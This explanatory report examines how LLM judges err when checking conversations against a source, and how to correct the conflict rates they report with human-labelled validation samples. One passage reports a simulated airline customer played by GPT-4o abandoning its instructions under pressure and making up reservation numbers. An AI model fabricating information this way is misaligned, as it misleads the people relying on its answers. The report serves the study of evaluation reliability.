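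Suppose a rater and a judge both grade 1,000 patient replies. They both flag 10, the judge alone flags 12, the rater alone flags 6, and both pass the other 972. The experts uphold 8 of the judge's 12 flags and 3 of the rater's 6, so they agree with the judge in 11 of the 18 disputes and with the rater in 7. That favours the judge, but two equally good graders would produce a split at least this uneven nearly half the time, so the researchers would need many more disputes to be confident that the judge is better.

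If all 10 shared flags are correct, the replies contain 21 known conflicts. The judge caught 18 of them (86%) and the rater 13 (62%). Suppose the experts recheck 200 of the 972 replies that both graders passed and find 2 more conflicts. That would suggest both graders missed about 10 conflicts, bringing the total to about 31. The judge's sensitivity would then fall to 58% and the rater's to 42%.

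## Errors judges make when checking a conversation against a source

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a judge is wrong, but not why. The cause often determines whether the reported conflict rate is too high or too low. For example, a judge that accepts wrong numbers will report too few conflicts, while one that blames the patient for the doctor's mistakes will report too many. Much of the evidence comes from GPT-4-class judges, and newer models may not share all of their weaknesses.

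### Small changes dismissed as unimportant

If a patient says her mother had a heart attack at 65, and the record gives 56, a judge might overlook the discrepancy. Or it might note that the ages differ, add that the family history is otherwise correct, and pass the reply. In the second case, the judge has found the conflict but treated it as too minor to count, which its instructions didn't ask it to do.

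A judge can notice a contradiction and still dismiss it as immaterial. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026) observed this with GPT-4o-mini. Their system uses the model to check passages from newly uploaded documents for contradictions with passages already in its collection. For one test, they prepared two versions of 100 documents, replacing some of the facts in the second version with others of the same type. GPT-4o-mini found 78.7% of the 221 conflicting pairs of passages. The pairs it missed were typically identical apart from one name or number, and it mentioned this difference but dismissed it.

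The same judge did worse on WikiContradict, a collection of real contradictions between Wikipedia passages. It found 67.4% of 190 contradictions, including 75.2% of the explicit ones but only 53.6% of those that require reasoning. In the hospital example, "Mum has never had a heart attack" explicitly contradicts the record. "Mum has never needed a heart specialist" contradicts it only if the judge assumes that people who have heart attacks see a heart specialist.

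These misses lower the conflict rate. Newer judges still accept some small substitutions, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the altered medical concepts in Shawon and colleagues' study.

### General knowledge in place of the source

A judge may also grade a statement against what it learned in training and disregard the source. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this by replacing the reference answers in a question-answering task, where the grading instructions required judges to accept the new answers as correct. Judges often failed to do so when the new reference contradicted what they had learned in training. When the new reference agreed with their training, their accuracy was almost the same as with the original references, so the failures evidently came from the conflict and not from an inability to follow the grading procedure.

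A judge that relies on its own knowledge instead of the source can make the conflict rate too high or too low. If a record lists a drug at ten times the usual dose, the judge may flag a patient who faithfully repeats that dose and pass one who contradicts the record by giving the usual dose. Good agents mostly repeat their source, so false alarms would probably outnumber misses.

A judge may rely on facts it learned in training instead of the source. This error is unlikely when the fact being checked is the age of an invented woman's mother, because no model has learned anything about her. It is more likely with a support bot for a well-known shop. If the judge learned in training that the shop has a 30-day return limit, but the current policy document gives 60 days, it may flag the correct answer. The study dates from January 2026, before the current frontier models, so it can't show how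 often they make this error.

### Additions and inferences flagged as faults

Judges sometimes confuse additions, such as the patient's remark about ibuprofen, with contradictions. Zahweh and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini on FEVER, a set of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. The model wrongly reported a conflict for 11.3% of the claims the evidence supported and 30.7% of the claims the evidence left undecided. On SICK, a set of sentence pairs, 19 of its 20 false alarms were on undecided pairs.

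False alarms also became more common as passages contained more claims. When the judge compared a Wikipedia introduction with a passage containing one supported claim, it raised 22 false alarms in 300 pairs. With six supported claims, it raised 56. A patient who chats about her job and her garden therefore gives the judge more opportunities for a false alarm than one who answers in a few words, even if neither contradicts the record.

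Asking the judge how confident it was did not help filter out these errors. Every conflict it reported on FEVER and SICK came with a confidence between 0.85 and 0.99, whether the report was right or wrong. The system discarded only conflicts below 0.40, so the filter never changed a verdict.

A related error is literalism, in which the judge treats a sound inference as an invention. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five models write one-sentence interpretations of excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 interpretations, and people scored a sample of 60. In one excerpt the speaker said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model described the speaker as astonished. Human raters gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it the equivalent of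 2 for faithfulness because it introduced information "not explicitly stated".

The judge also rewarded interpretations that stayed on topic but added little insight. In one excerpt, a speaker began "So we're talking about a PD", meaning professional development, and a model wrote that the interviewee was discussing professional development. The judge gave this full marks for correctness, but human raters gave it an average of 2.44 because the speaker was only acknowledging a change of topic.

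The human scores average ratings for accuracy, nuance and coherence, so they don't measure quite the same thing as the judge's scores for faithfulness or correctness. A dull restatement can be faithful, and a judge of faithfulness should pass it. The low score for the astonished speaker is better evidence of an error. But Han and colleagues selected these examples because the scores were furthest apart, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is.

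If the record describes the hospital patient as "breathless after only a few steps", she might reasonably say that she can't manage the stairs at home. A literal judge would mark this as unsupported. That would raise any error rate that counts unsupported statements, but it would raise the factual-conflict rate only if the judge also treated the statement as a contradiction. A judge that relies on familiar wording could make the opposite mistake and pass a statement that contradicts the record. For example, it may pass "Mum's heart attack at 56 turned out to be indigestion", which reuses the record's words but denies that the heart attack happened.

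Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini are from 2024. These results are a reason to check a newer judge for the same errors, but they don't show that it makes them as often.

### Grading the wrong speaker

A judge that fails to keep the speakers apart may count one speaker's mistake against the other. For example, a doctor might ask a patient how long her father has had heart trouble, although her record mentions only her mother's heart attack. If the patient answers "It was Mum who had the heart attack", her answer matches the record, but the judge may still penalize her for the doctor's mistake.

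In *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training*, Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht (2026) built a simulated client for trainee counsellors to practise with and tested it on 164 counsellor messages. About a third of the messages were deliberately awkward, such as asking for the longest river in the world or advising a mother to lock her son in a room until he told the truth. GPT-4 Turbo and three people then rated whether each of the client's replies fitted the conversation.

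GPT-4 Turbo rated 30% of the replies incoherent, compared with 2%, 2% and 8% for the three human raters. Over half of the replies it rejected were answers to the awkward messages, and its explanations mostly cited faults in the counsellor's messages, which had repeated a question, changed the subject or given unethical advice. GPT-4 and the human raters had largely agreed on an earlier set of conversations without such messages.

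The overlap between two raters is the number of replies both called coherent divided by the number that at least one did. It exceeded 87% for every pair of people but reached at most 69% between GPT-4 Turbo and a person. Much of that difference arises because GPT-4 Turbo rejected more replies. It accepted only 114 of the 164, while the strictest person accepted 140, so their overlap could have been at most about 81% even if that person had accepted all 114.

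The rubric may have contributed. The judge was supposed to evaluate only the client's message, but the criteria also included a smooth conversation "without abrupt changes of topic". When the counsellor suddenly asks about rivers, the topic changes abruptly, whatever the client replies. The human raters had essentially the same instructions but mostly understood that this was not the client's fault.

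A judge that grades the wrong speaker counts too many faults, especially in tests with difficult or hostile users. The newest judge in the study was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now old.

### Leniency towards fluent text

A patient might tell a moving, detailed and realistic story about her father's heart attack at 56. Most of the details match the record, except that the record is about her mother. A judge that treats a convincing story as correct will miss the conflict.

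Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CLExEval*, tested judges on 142 outputs about rare diseases that medically trained raters had marked as clinical failures. The judges had the full case, the scoring rubric and the correct diagnosis. They still gave passing scores to many of the failures:

| Judge | Failures passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8 billion parameters | 56.7% |
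| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, 8 billion, a medical model | 100% |

In one case, a model's reasoning contained signs of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage further along. Human raters gave the diagnosis zero, while the automated judges gave it full marks.

Ajmal M. and colleagues attribute the leniency to fluent, well-organized explanations, but they did not test the same errors in clumsier prose. Their results suggest another cause. The judges saw each model's reasoning as well as its final answer, and the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in the reasoning for 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers and 44.0% of HuatuoGPT-o1's. A judge that found the diagnosis there might have given credit for it without checking whether the final answer matched.

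The test also contained only conversations that should have failed. HuatuoGPT-o1 passed every one for which it gave a valid score, which could be because they were well written or because it passes everything.

More recent judges can still accept a conversation that only appears to have gone well. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) studied customer-service agents talking to simulated customers. They could check task completion mostly with programs, for example by inspecting the final state of the booking database. Their main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rated the conversations under two prompts. One gave it the customer's goal and the agent's actions and asked about service quality, including whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the task. The other hid both and asked how the conversation would have felt to the customer. Three people separately rated their satisfaction with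 a sample of 150 conversations.

| Rater | Task failures among approved conversations | Task failures among all conversations rated |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with goal and actions | 20.0% | 40.2% |
| Judge with the conversation only | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Human panel, satisfaction | 57.5% | 57.3% |

Human satisfaction ratings did not indicate whether the agent had succeeded. One deliberately weakened version of an agent scored zero because its conversation ended before the task was finished, yet people rated it higher than any other weakened version. The judge's approval was a better indicator of success when the judge had access to the agent's actions, but one in five of the conversations it approved had still failed.

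These figures measure task success rather than faithfulness, so they can't serve as error rates for a conflict judge. They suggest that both people and recent models can approve of a transcript without noticing a serious failure in it. A judge that mistakes a pleasant conversation for a faithful one will report too few conflicts.

### Weak sensitivity to the number of errors

A judge that rates a whole conversation may give the same low score to a simulated patient who gets only her mother's age wrong and to one who also misstates her medicines, her symptoms and when they began. Once the judge has found enough to call the conversation unfaithful, further errors may make little difference to the score.

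Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues measured how closely scores track the number of errors in an answer in *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026). They took 100 factual questions with long answers and wrote five versions of each answer, ranging from a correct paraphrase to one with most of its main facts changed. For example, in an answer about US Independence Day, the mildest altered version changed July 4, 1776 to August 5, 1776. Later versions changed the year and then claimed that the country had been under Spanish rule.

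Six judge models scored each version against the correct answer. Kendall's tau was then calculated, which here would be −1 if scores always fell as errors accumulated and 0 if there were no relationship. The judges' values ranged from −0.70 to −0.86, compared with −0.94 to −0.96 for methods that split each answer into claims and checked each one separately.

Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.86 as a judge, but −0.94 when it only split the answers into claims and a small specialized model checked them, so the difference is not just due to a better model. The judges usually rated answers with more errors lower, but less consistently than the claim-checking methods did. One judge, Prometheus 2, gave fairly similar scores across the whole range.

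This weakness does not affect the share of conversations that contain at least one conflict, as long as the judge finds one. If the judge stops listing conflicts early, the rate per claim or per turn will be too low, and a very unfaithful agent can look only slightly worse than a fairly careful one. The experiments date from 2025 and tested open-weight judges on single answers, so the size of the effect in current judges is unknown.

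GPT-4o-mini was good at finding a single false claim among true ones in Zahweh and colleagues' tests. It found 84.3% of contradictions when five true claims surrounded the false one, compared with 85.3% when the false claim stood alone.

### Broken instructions that look normal

Some of the hardest faults to detect are ordinary-sounding replies that contradict the simulated person's instructions. For example, a simulated hospital patient might be instructed not to remember the name of her tablets. At first she says she doesn't remember, but when the doctor insists, she names a common blood-pressure drug. The judge can only notice the error by checking her reply against the instructions.

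Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) report a very similar real case in *PIPA*, a method for evaluating AI agents that they later renamed AURA. They read 50 conversations in which GPT-4o played an airline customer, checking everything the customer said against its instructions. One customer was supposed not to remember a reservation number. At first it said it didn't remember, but when the agent said the number was needed to proceed, the customer claimed to remember it and began making up numbers.

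The simulated customer broke its instructions in 11 of the 50 conversations (22%). Some breaches were omissions, such as never asking for the extra baggage the instructions required. Others involved conditions, such as failing to use a different form of payment when the cost exceeded $100.

Kim and colleagues report that a judge model missed many cases, so they relied on people instead. They don't name the model they tried for this check or give its miss rate. The judge may have missed omissions because they leave no sentence to compare with the instructions, and broken conditions because it first had to work out whether the condition applied.

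Forgetting to ask for baggage is only a breach of procedure, while claiming to remember the reservation number also contradicts what the instructions say about the customer. A judge that misses such contradictions underestimates the simulator's conflict rate. This can also distort the evaluation of the agent, which may fail because the customer gave it false information. A judge that grades only the agent could then count the customer's mistake against the agent. The study did not test whether judges newer than those of 2025 catch more of these breaches.

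### Long conversations

A contradiction is harder for a judge to catch when the two statements are far apart. A patient might say that she has never smoked and, twenty turns later, that she quit two years ago. Each statement sounds reasonable on its own, so the judge has to compare them.

*Dialogue You Can Trust* (Ebubechukwu, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2024) suggested that GPT-4o could label errors in conversations about as well as people. The model labelled 108 conversations between people and chatbots that two people had already labelled. Its accuracy on self-contradictions was close to the agreement between the two people, though people did significantly better on incorrect facts. However, the scoring favored GPT-4o, because when the two people disagreed, the researchers compared it with whichever of them had given the same answer as GPT-4o.

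*SKG-Eval* (2026) compares a judge's scores with scores from a program that tracks what each speaker has claimed. The judge gave most of the tested models scores above 0.95 out of 1. GPT-OSS-20B's conversations averaged 0.988 from the judge but 0.766 from the program. The gap was especially visible when conflicting claims were several turns apart.

The two scores measure different things, and the program could flag faults that aren't there, so its lower score does not prove that the judge was wrong. The results may also be consistent with those from 2024. GPT-4o had to look for specific faults, whereas when a judge gives one overall score, good individual replies can outweigh a contradiction between them.

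A harder test is to make the judge identify the flaw. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generated pairs of conversations about the same documents and planted one flaw in one turn of the worse conversation. The seven types of flaw included contradicting an earlier answer and inventing an answer not in the documents. A judge received credit only if it chose the better conversation and correctly identified both the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

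Among the 21 judges tested, the weaker ones tended to put flaws of every type into a single category. Such a judge might correctly flag the patient's second statement about smoking but call it an invented answer. The total number of faults would be right, but the counts for each label would be wrong, and the factual-conflict rate could be too high or too low, depending on which label the judge overuses. Tang and colleagues rewrote the prompt for a mid-ranked judge to target its mistakes, but this did not make it competitive with the best judges at a similar cost.

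The benchmark has no separate category for simple factual errors, so it does not measure how often these judges miss a direct contradiction of the documents. Its results do show that identifying faults in long, document-based conversations still distinguishes strong judges from weak ones in 2026.

### Changes in the prompt

Rewording the prompt can also change a judge's verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, wording each request in different ways. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, even after accounting for how often each judge disagreed with itself on an identical prompt. The loss was largest, at 0.181, on the task that used an ordered scale, and the next largest was 0.057. A rating from 1 to 5 may therefore be more sensitive to wording than a yes-or-no question, though other differences between the tasks could also explain the gap.

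*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found a smaller effect when Qwen3.5-397B graded 300 conversations under two prompts. The second prompt asked for evidence and reasons before the verdict and used a different output format. Of the 299 conversations with two valid results, 275 (92.0%) received the same verdict both times, and the other 24 changed in no clear pattern. The study did not run the original prompt twice, so some of those 24 verdicts might have changed even without a new prompt.

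Rewording can also have a large and systematic effect. Zahweh and colleagues used one prompt to check new documents and another to check passages just before answering a question. They intended the second to be stricter about what counts as a conflict. It required both passages to be about the same entity, time and attribute, and their values to be mutually exclusive. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both cases, the results were:

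| Test | Prompt for new documents | Prompt meant to be stricter |
|---|---|---|
| SICK: contradictions found | 94.4% | 99.3% |
| SICK: undecided pairs wrongly flagged | 13% | 49% |
| FEVER passages with six claims: contradictions found | 84.3% | 52.0% |

With the second prompt, the judge reported too many conflicts in short sentences and missed many in longer passages. Zahweh and colleagues think the prompt's four conditions made the judge settle on a single pair of claims to compare. A judge that settled on the patient's age, for instance, could overlook what she said about her mother. The prompts also contained different numbers of worked examples, so the conditions may not be the only cause. Still, the stricter definition did not reduce the number of flags on SICK.

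### Repeated runs

A judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt and conversation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes this random variation from systematic bias, sensitivity to the prompt and disagreement between judges. Researchers often set a model's temperature, which controls randomness in its choice of words, to zero. This reduces the variation but does not remove it.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times at temperature zero on the same 50 pairs of chatbot answers. The model gave the same verdict every time on 40 of them. On the other ten, two randomly chosen runs disagreed about a third of the time, or 6.4% of the time across all 50 pairs. The same chatbot won overall in every run.

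*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared two closely matched models and found that an identical rerun changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. The overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Changing the judge moved the overall score by up to four points.

Judges in both studies chose between two answers, so the rates may differ when a judge checks one reply against a record. The closest evidence comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), in which a judge called Luna graded single answers against written criteria and gave the same grade on 71 of 82 repeated items (86.6%). The study also tested Jev, a model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. When Jev graded one set of chemistry answers five times, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, always on items with an average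 probability close to 50%.

Conversations probably contain borderline cases. A judge might mark "Mum was about sixty" as a conflict in one run and an acceptable approximation in the next. This random variation does not consistently raise or lower the conflict rate, but the way a researcher combines several runs can.

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 replies. It flags 30 of them on every run and has an even chance of flagging each of another 40, independently each time. A single run will flag about 50 replies, usually between 44 and 56, for a conflict rate of roughly 5%. If a researcher runs the judge five times, the rate is about 6.9% when counting every reply flagged at least once and about 3.1% when counting only those flagged all five times.

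## From verdicts to a factual-conflict rate

A researcher with one verdict per reply can still report several conflict rates, depending on what counts as one item and which items go into the total. The judge's errors then shift whichever rate the researcher chooses.

### Claims, turns and conversations

Suppose the simulated hospital patient has 50 conversations, gives ten replies in each, and makes three claims about her health in every reply. A judge finds 12 claims that contradict her record, spread over ten replies across six conversations.

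| Unit | With a conflict | Total | Factual-conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 12 | 1,500 | 0.8% |
| Turn (one reply) | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |
| Conversation | 6 | 50 | 12.0% |

All three rates are correct, but they measure different things. The rate per conversation measures how often the patient misleads a doctor at least once. The rate per claim is better for comparing a talkative patient with a terse one, though it depends on how the judge splits sentences into claims.

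Readers can't convert a per-turn conflict rate into a per-conversation rate without knowing how the conflicts are spread across conversations. The ten faulty replies could all have come from one conversation or from ten different ones, so conflicts in 2% of turns could affect anywhere from 2% to 20% of conversations.

A per-conversation rate also magnifies false alarms. A judge that passes 96.8% of clean turns will wrongly flag about 28% of clean ten-turn conversations if its false alarms are independent across turns.

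### Which replies count

For TeleMedBench, Zhu and colleagues leave out replies that the record can neither confirm nor refute, whether they are small talk or unsupported details. The physicians who checked *GPAgentBench-2K* instead counted small talk as consistent and unsupported details as errors.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 replies, 600 make a claim that the record can confirm or refute. Twelve of the 600 contradict the record, and 15 other replies contain an unsupported detail. By TeleMedBench's rule, the error rate is 12 in 600, or 2.0%. Dividing the same 12 by all 1,000 replies gives 1.2%. The physicians' rule also counts the 15 replies with unsupported details, which gives 27 in 1,000, or 2.7%.

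TeleMedBench's exclusion is reasonable for measuring contradictions, since small talk would otherwise dilute the rate, but it also hides inventions. The simulator's instructions allow it to make up a minor detail when a real patient could not plausibly say "I don't know", but forbid it to invent test results. Inventing a test result that the record neither confirms nor rules out would still not change its factual accuracy.

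The factual-conflict rate also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose one conversation has four checkable replies and another has 20, with one conflict in each. Pooling the replies gives 2 in 24, or 8.3%. Zhu and colleagues average over conversations, which would give 15%, the mean of 25% and 5%, because the conflict in the short conversation counts five times as much as the one in the long conversation.

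### What an imperfect judge reports

A judge's flags come from two sources. Let t be the true conflict rate, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. Conflicts make up a share t of the turns, and the judge flags a share Se of them. The remaining 1 − t are clean, and the judge wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of those. The expected reported rate, r, is the sum:

r = t × Se + (1 − t) × (1 − Sp)

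The judge in the earlier 200-turn example had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 96.8%. Suppose it grades two agents with true conflict rates of 2% and 8%:

| True rate | Conflicts caught | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| 8% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.7% |

One agent contradicts its source four times as often as the other, but its reported rate is less than twice as high. The reported rate is double the true rate for the more faithful agent and slightly below the true rate for the other.

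Rearranging the formula makes the reason clearer:

r = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × t

An agent that never contradicts its source would still get a reported rate of 3.2%, all of it false alarms. Each percentage point of true conflicts adds only 0.57 points to the reported rate. False alarms and misses cancel out at a true rate of about 7.4%. The reported rate is too high below that point and too low above it.

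*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this version of the formula to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the judge's reported rate. To show that an agent's true conflict rate is below 2%, a researcher should test whether this judge's reported rate is below 4.3%. Requiring a reported rate below 2% would fail every agent, even one with no conflicts.

### Three judges of one simulator

In TeleMedBench, published in November 2026, the three judges described earlier put the patient simulator's factual accuracy between 97.89% (GPT-6.1-Sol) and 99.54% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). These accuracies are close, but they imply error rates of 2.11% and 0.46%, so the choice of judge changes the error rate by a factor of about 4.6.

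Very different explanations fit these figures. If Gemini is right about every reply, the true rate is 0.46%, and GPT-6.1-Sol catches every conflict but also wrongly flags about 1.7% of clean replies. If GPT-6.1-Sol is right about every reply, the true rate is 2.11%, and Gemini misses nearly four in five conflicts. In the first case, GPT-6.1-Sol's specificity would be 98.3%, which would look excellent in most validation studies but would still be low enough to explain the whole gap.

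People could probably distinguish these explanations by labelling a few dozen replies that GPT-6.1-Sol marked wrong and Gemini accepted. Nearly all would contain conflicts if GPT-6.1-Sol is right, and almost none would if Gemini is. These labels would not reveal conflicts that all three judges missed, so the true rate could still be above 2.11%. Zhu and colleagues report no human check of these verdicts.

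They conclude that the simulator's replies are grounded in the record, and each of the three scores supports this for most replies. The difference between the scores matters more over a whole consultation. With ten checkable replies and independent errors, an error rate of 0.46% would give the doctor at least one false fact in about 4.5% of consultations. At 2.11%, it would be about 19%, and the simulator's errors could then cause some of the failures that the benchmark attributes to doctor agents.

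### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a researcher knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, solving the formula for t recovers the true rate:

t = (r − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on medical screening tests. It subtracts the false alarms that a perfect agent would get, then scales up the remainder to allow for missed conflicts. With the judge above, a reported 4.3% becomes (4.3 − 3.2) / 0.568, or 2.0%, and a reported 7.7% becomes 8.0%, which recovers the fourfold difference.

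In practice the researcher has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a validation sample. In the 200-turn example, the judge caught six of ten conflicts and raised six false alarms on 190 clean turns. Another sample of the same size could easily have given slightly different counts, and the corrected rates would change a great deal:

| Validation sample | Corrected rate if the judge reports 4.3% | Corrected rate if the judge reports 7.7% |
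|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 conflicts caught, 6 false alarms | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 4 of 10 caught, 6 false alarms | 3.1% | 12.3% |
| 8 of 10 caught, 6 false alarms | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| 6 of 10 caught, 3 false alarms | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| 6 of 10 caught, 9 false alarms | Below zero | 5.4% |

A negative corrected rate means that the judge flagged fewer turns than its estimated false alarms alone would produce. Researchers usually report it as zero, since a true rate can't be negative. They can't estimate sensitivity, and so can't apply the formula, if the validation sample contains no conflicts. If it contains only one or two, the estimated sensitivity may be so low that the denominator is close to zero, and the corrected rate can then take almost any value.

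### An interval for the corrected rate

A corrected rate therefore needs an interval that includes the uncertainty of the validation sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt one from veterinary statistics. They count correct answers instead of faults, so what they call sensitivity is specificity here, and the reverse. In this report's terms, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

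[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/a + t² × Se(1 − Se)/b ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of turns the judge graded, and a and b are the numbers of clean turns and conflicts in the validation sample. The three terms in the large brackets are the uncertainty from the judged turns, from the specificity and from the sensitivity. Dividing by the square of Se + Sp − 1 makes all three larger when the judge is poor.

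Small samples can make this variance misleadingly low. If the judge had caught all 10 conflicts, the formula would give a sensitivity of 100% with no uncertainty. Lee and colleagues therefore add one success and one failure to each validation count, so that 6 of 10 becomes 7 of 12. They also shift the middle of the interval slightly and cut the interval off at 0% and 100%.

If the judge has graded 10,000 turns from each agent, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 6.2% for the agent with a reported rate of 4.3%, and from 2.5% to 14.4% for the agent at 7.7%. Grading more turns with the judge would barely narrow these intervals. For the lower rate, more than 90% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, even though people labelled 190 clean turns and only ten conflicts. Nearly all of that agent's turns are clean, so a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate applies to almost every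 turn.

Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing human labels between conflicts and clean turns. For 200 labels and the lower rate, it gives roughly 27 conflicts and 173 clean turns. However, the rule assumes a judge that is nearly always right. Minimizing the variance directly gives about 11 conflicts and 189 clean turns, close to the original split. Searching for extra conflicts can show what the judge misses, but it would barely narrow this interval.

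In simulations with 200 validation labels, Lee and colleagues' interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval that ignored the judge's errors almost never did. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's. For the six chatbots, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. That width may be tolerable for a win rate near 50%, but it does little to distinguish a conflict rate of 2% from one of 8%.

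The correction also works with more than two labels, which would let a researcher estimate supported, unsupported and conflicting statements together. This requires knowing how often the judge confuses each label with every other. Lee and colleagues simulated a version with six labels, and the corrected counts were usually closer to the truth than the raw ones. For one label that applied to 50 of 1,000 items, though, the corrected count was no closer, averaging 57 where the judge's raw count averaged 43. These averages cover only ten runs, so the result may have been chance, but rare labels have the fewest validation items and are therefore the hardest to correct.

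### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct the rate is to measure how far the judge's total is off, without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for studies that combine a few real measurements with many machine predictions, in fields such as astronomy and ecology. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating decision policies, writes out the estimate of an average. For conflicts, it amounts to:

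corrected rate = judge's rate on all the turns + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled turns

In the 200-turn example, people found conflicts in 5% of the turns and the judge flagged 6%, so the correction is −1 percentage point. If the judge flags 5.8% of all the same bot's turns, the corrected rate is 4.8%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is close, at 4.6%.

The method makes no assumptions about how the judge works, but the labelled turns must be representative of the turns the judge graded. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which reviews both corrections for yes-or-no verdicts, takes its labelled and unlabelled items from the same sample. A researcher who oversamples conflicts must therefore weight the items before applying the method.

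The bot's correction would be wrong for the agents with true rates of 2% and 8%. Subtracting one point from their reported rates gives 3.3% and 6.7%. At a true rate of 5%, missed conflicts offset most of the false alarms, so the reported rate is only one point too high. At 2% there are fewer conflicts to miss, so the reported rate is 2.3 points too high, while at 8% the judge misses enough conflicts that the rate is 0.3 points too low.

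Lee and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation that kept the true accuracy of the test items at 50% and varied the accuracy of the labelled items from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two differed, while Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. Rogan–Gladen can therefore be used with a validation sample that has extra conflicts, as long as the researcher didn't pick them because the judge had flagged them. But the judge must have the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets of items, and it may not if the two sets come from different agents.

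### A rate corrected by a human audit

In *EVIDENTIALRAG*, Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026) applied a correction of this kind to their main result. Their system answers questions from retrieved passages and is supposed to notice when the passages disagree. A judge model decided whether each response contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. The rate therefore counts responses, and it is broader than a factual-conflict rate because it includes unsupported claims.

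On questions with unreliable or contradictory passages, Hossain and colleagues' system had a hallucination rate of 33.1% according to the judge. After two people independently labelled 200 responses and settled their disagreements, Hossain and colleagues added a fixed 1.7 points to that rate and reported 34.8%. The best competing system's rate of 45.3% does not appear to include a correction. Adding 1.7 points to that rate as well would have widened the gap, so correcting only their own system's rate did not favor it.

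They report the corrected rate as 34.8% ± 1.2%, but the 1.2 covers only the variation between three runs, not the uncertainty of the audit. On 200 responses, an offset of 1.7 points is a net difference of three or four responses. The judge seems to have disagreed with people on roughly a tenth of the labels. At that rate the offset has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so it could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to +6. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating which sources of randomness an interval covers, and reporting the validation sample's size and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals for the last two.

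The audit sample was also stratified, and it deliberately included both correct and incorrect answers from every system and dataset. A difference measured on such a sample applies to one system on one type of question only if the results are reweighted or the judge's net error is the same everywhere.

Hossain and colleagues take the small shift as support for using the judge at scale. The shift is good evidence that the judge's errors nearly cancelled at a rate of about one third, but the same judge could be much further off for a rare fault. If it disagreed with people on exactly 10% of responses, an offset of 1.7 points would imply a sensitivity of about 83% and a specificity of about 94%. The measured rate would then be 7.9% for an agent whose true rate was 2%.

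### How many human labels a rare conflict requires

Since every correction needs human labels, a researcher could also skip the judge and calculate the rate directly from those labels. People would have to label about 750 randomly chosen turns to estimate a 2% conflict rate to within one percentage point.

Using a judge can increase that number. The table gives the approximate number of labelled turns that would give the same precision, assuming a random validation sample and an unlimited supply of judged turns. It also includes PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference.

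| Method | Judge with 60% sensitivity, 96.8% specificity | Judge with 90% sensitivity, 99.5% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 750 | 750 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4,100 | 320 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1,500 | 260 |
| PPI++ | 640 | 220 |

Rogan–Gladen does so badly with the weaker judge because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors and ignores how many conflicts people found. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which it needs fewer human labels than an estimate from human labels alone. At a true conflict rate of 2%, a judge equally accurate on conflicts and clean turns would have to be right about 98.1% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons met the conditions for that task, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met them on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

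Prediction-powered inference can give wider intervals than human labels alone when the predictions are poor. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adding a weight on the judge's verdicts and choosing its value from the data. The saving over human labels alone is about 15% with the weaker judge, whose best weight is only about a quarter, and 70% with the better judge.

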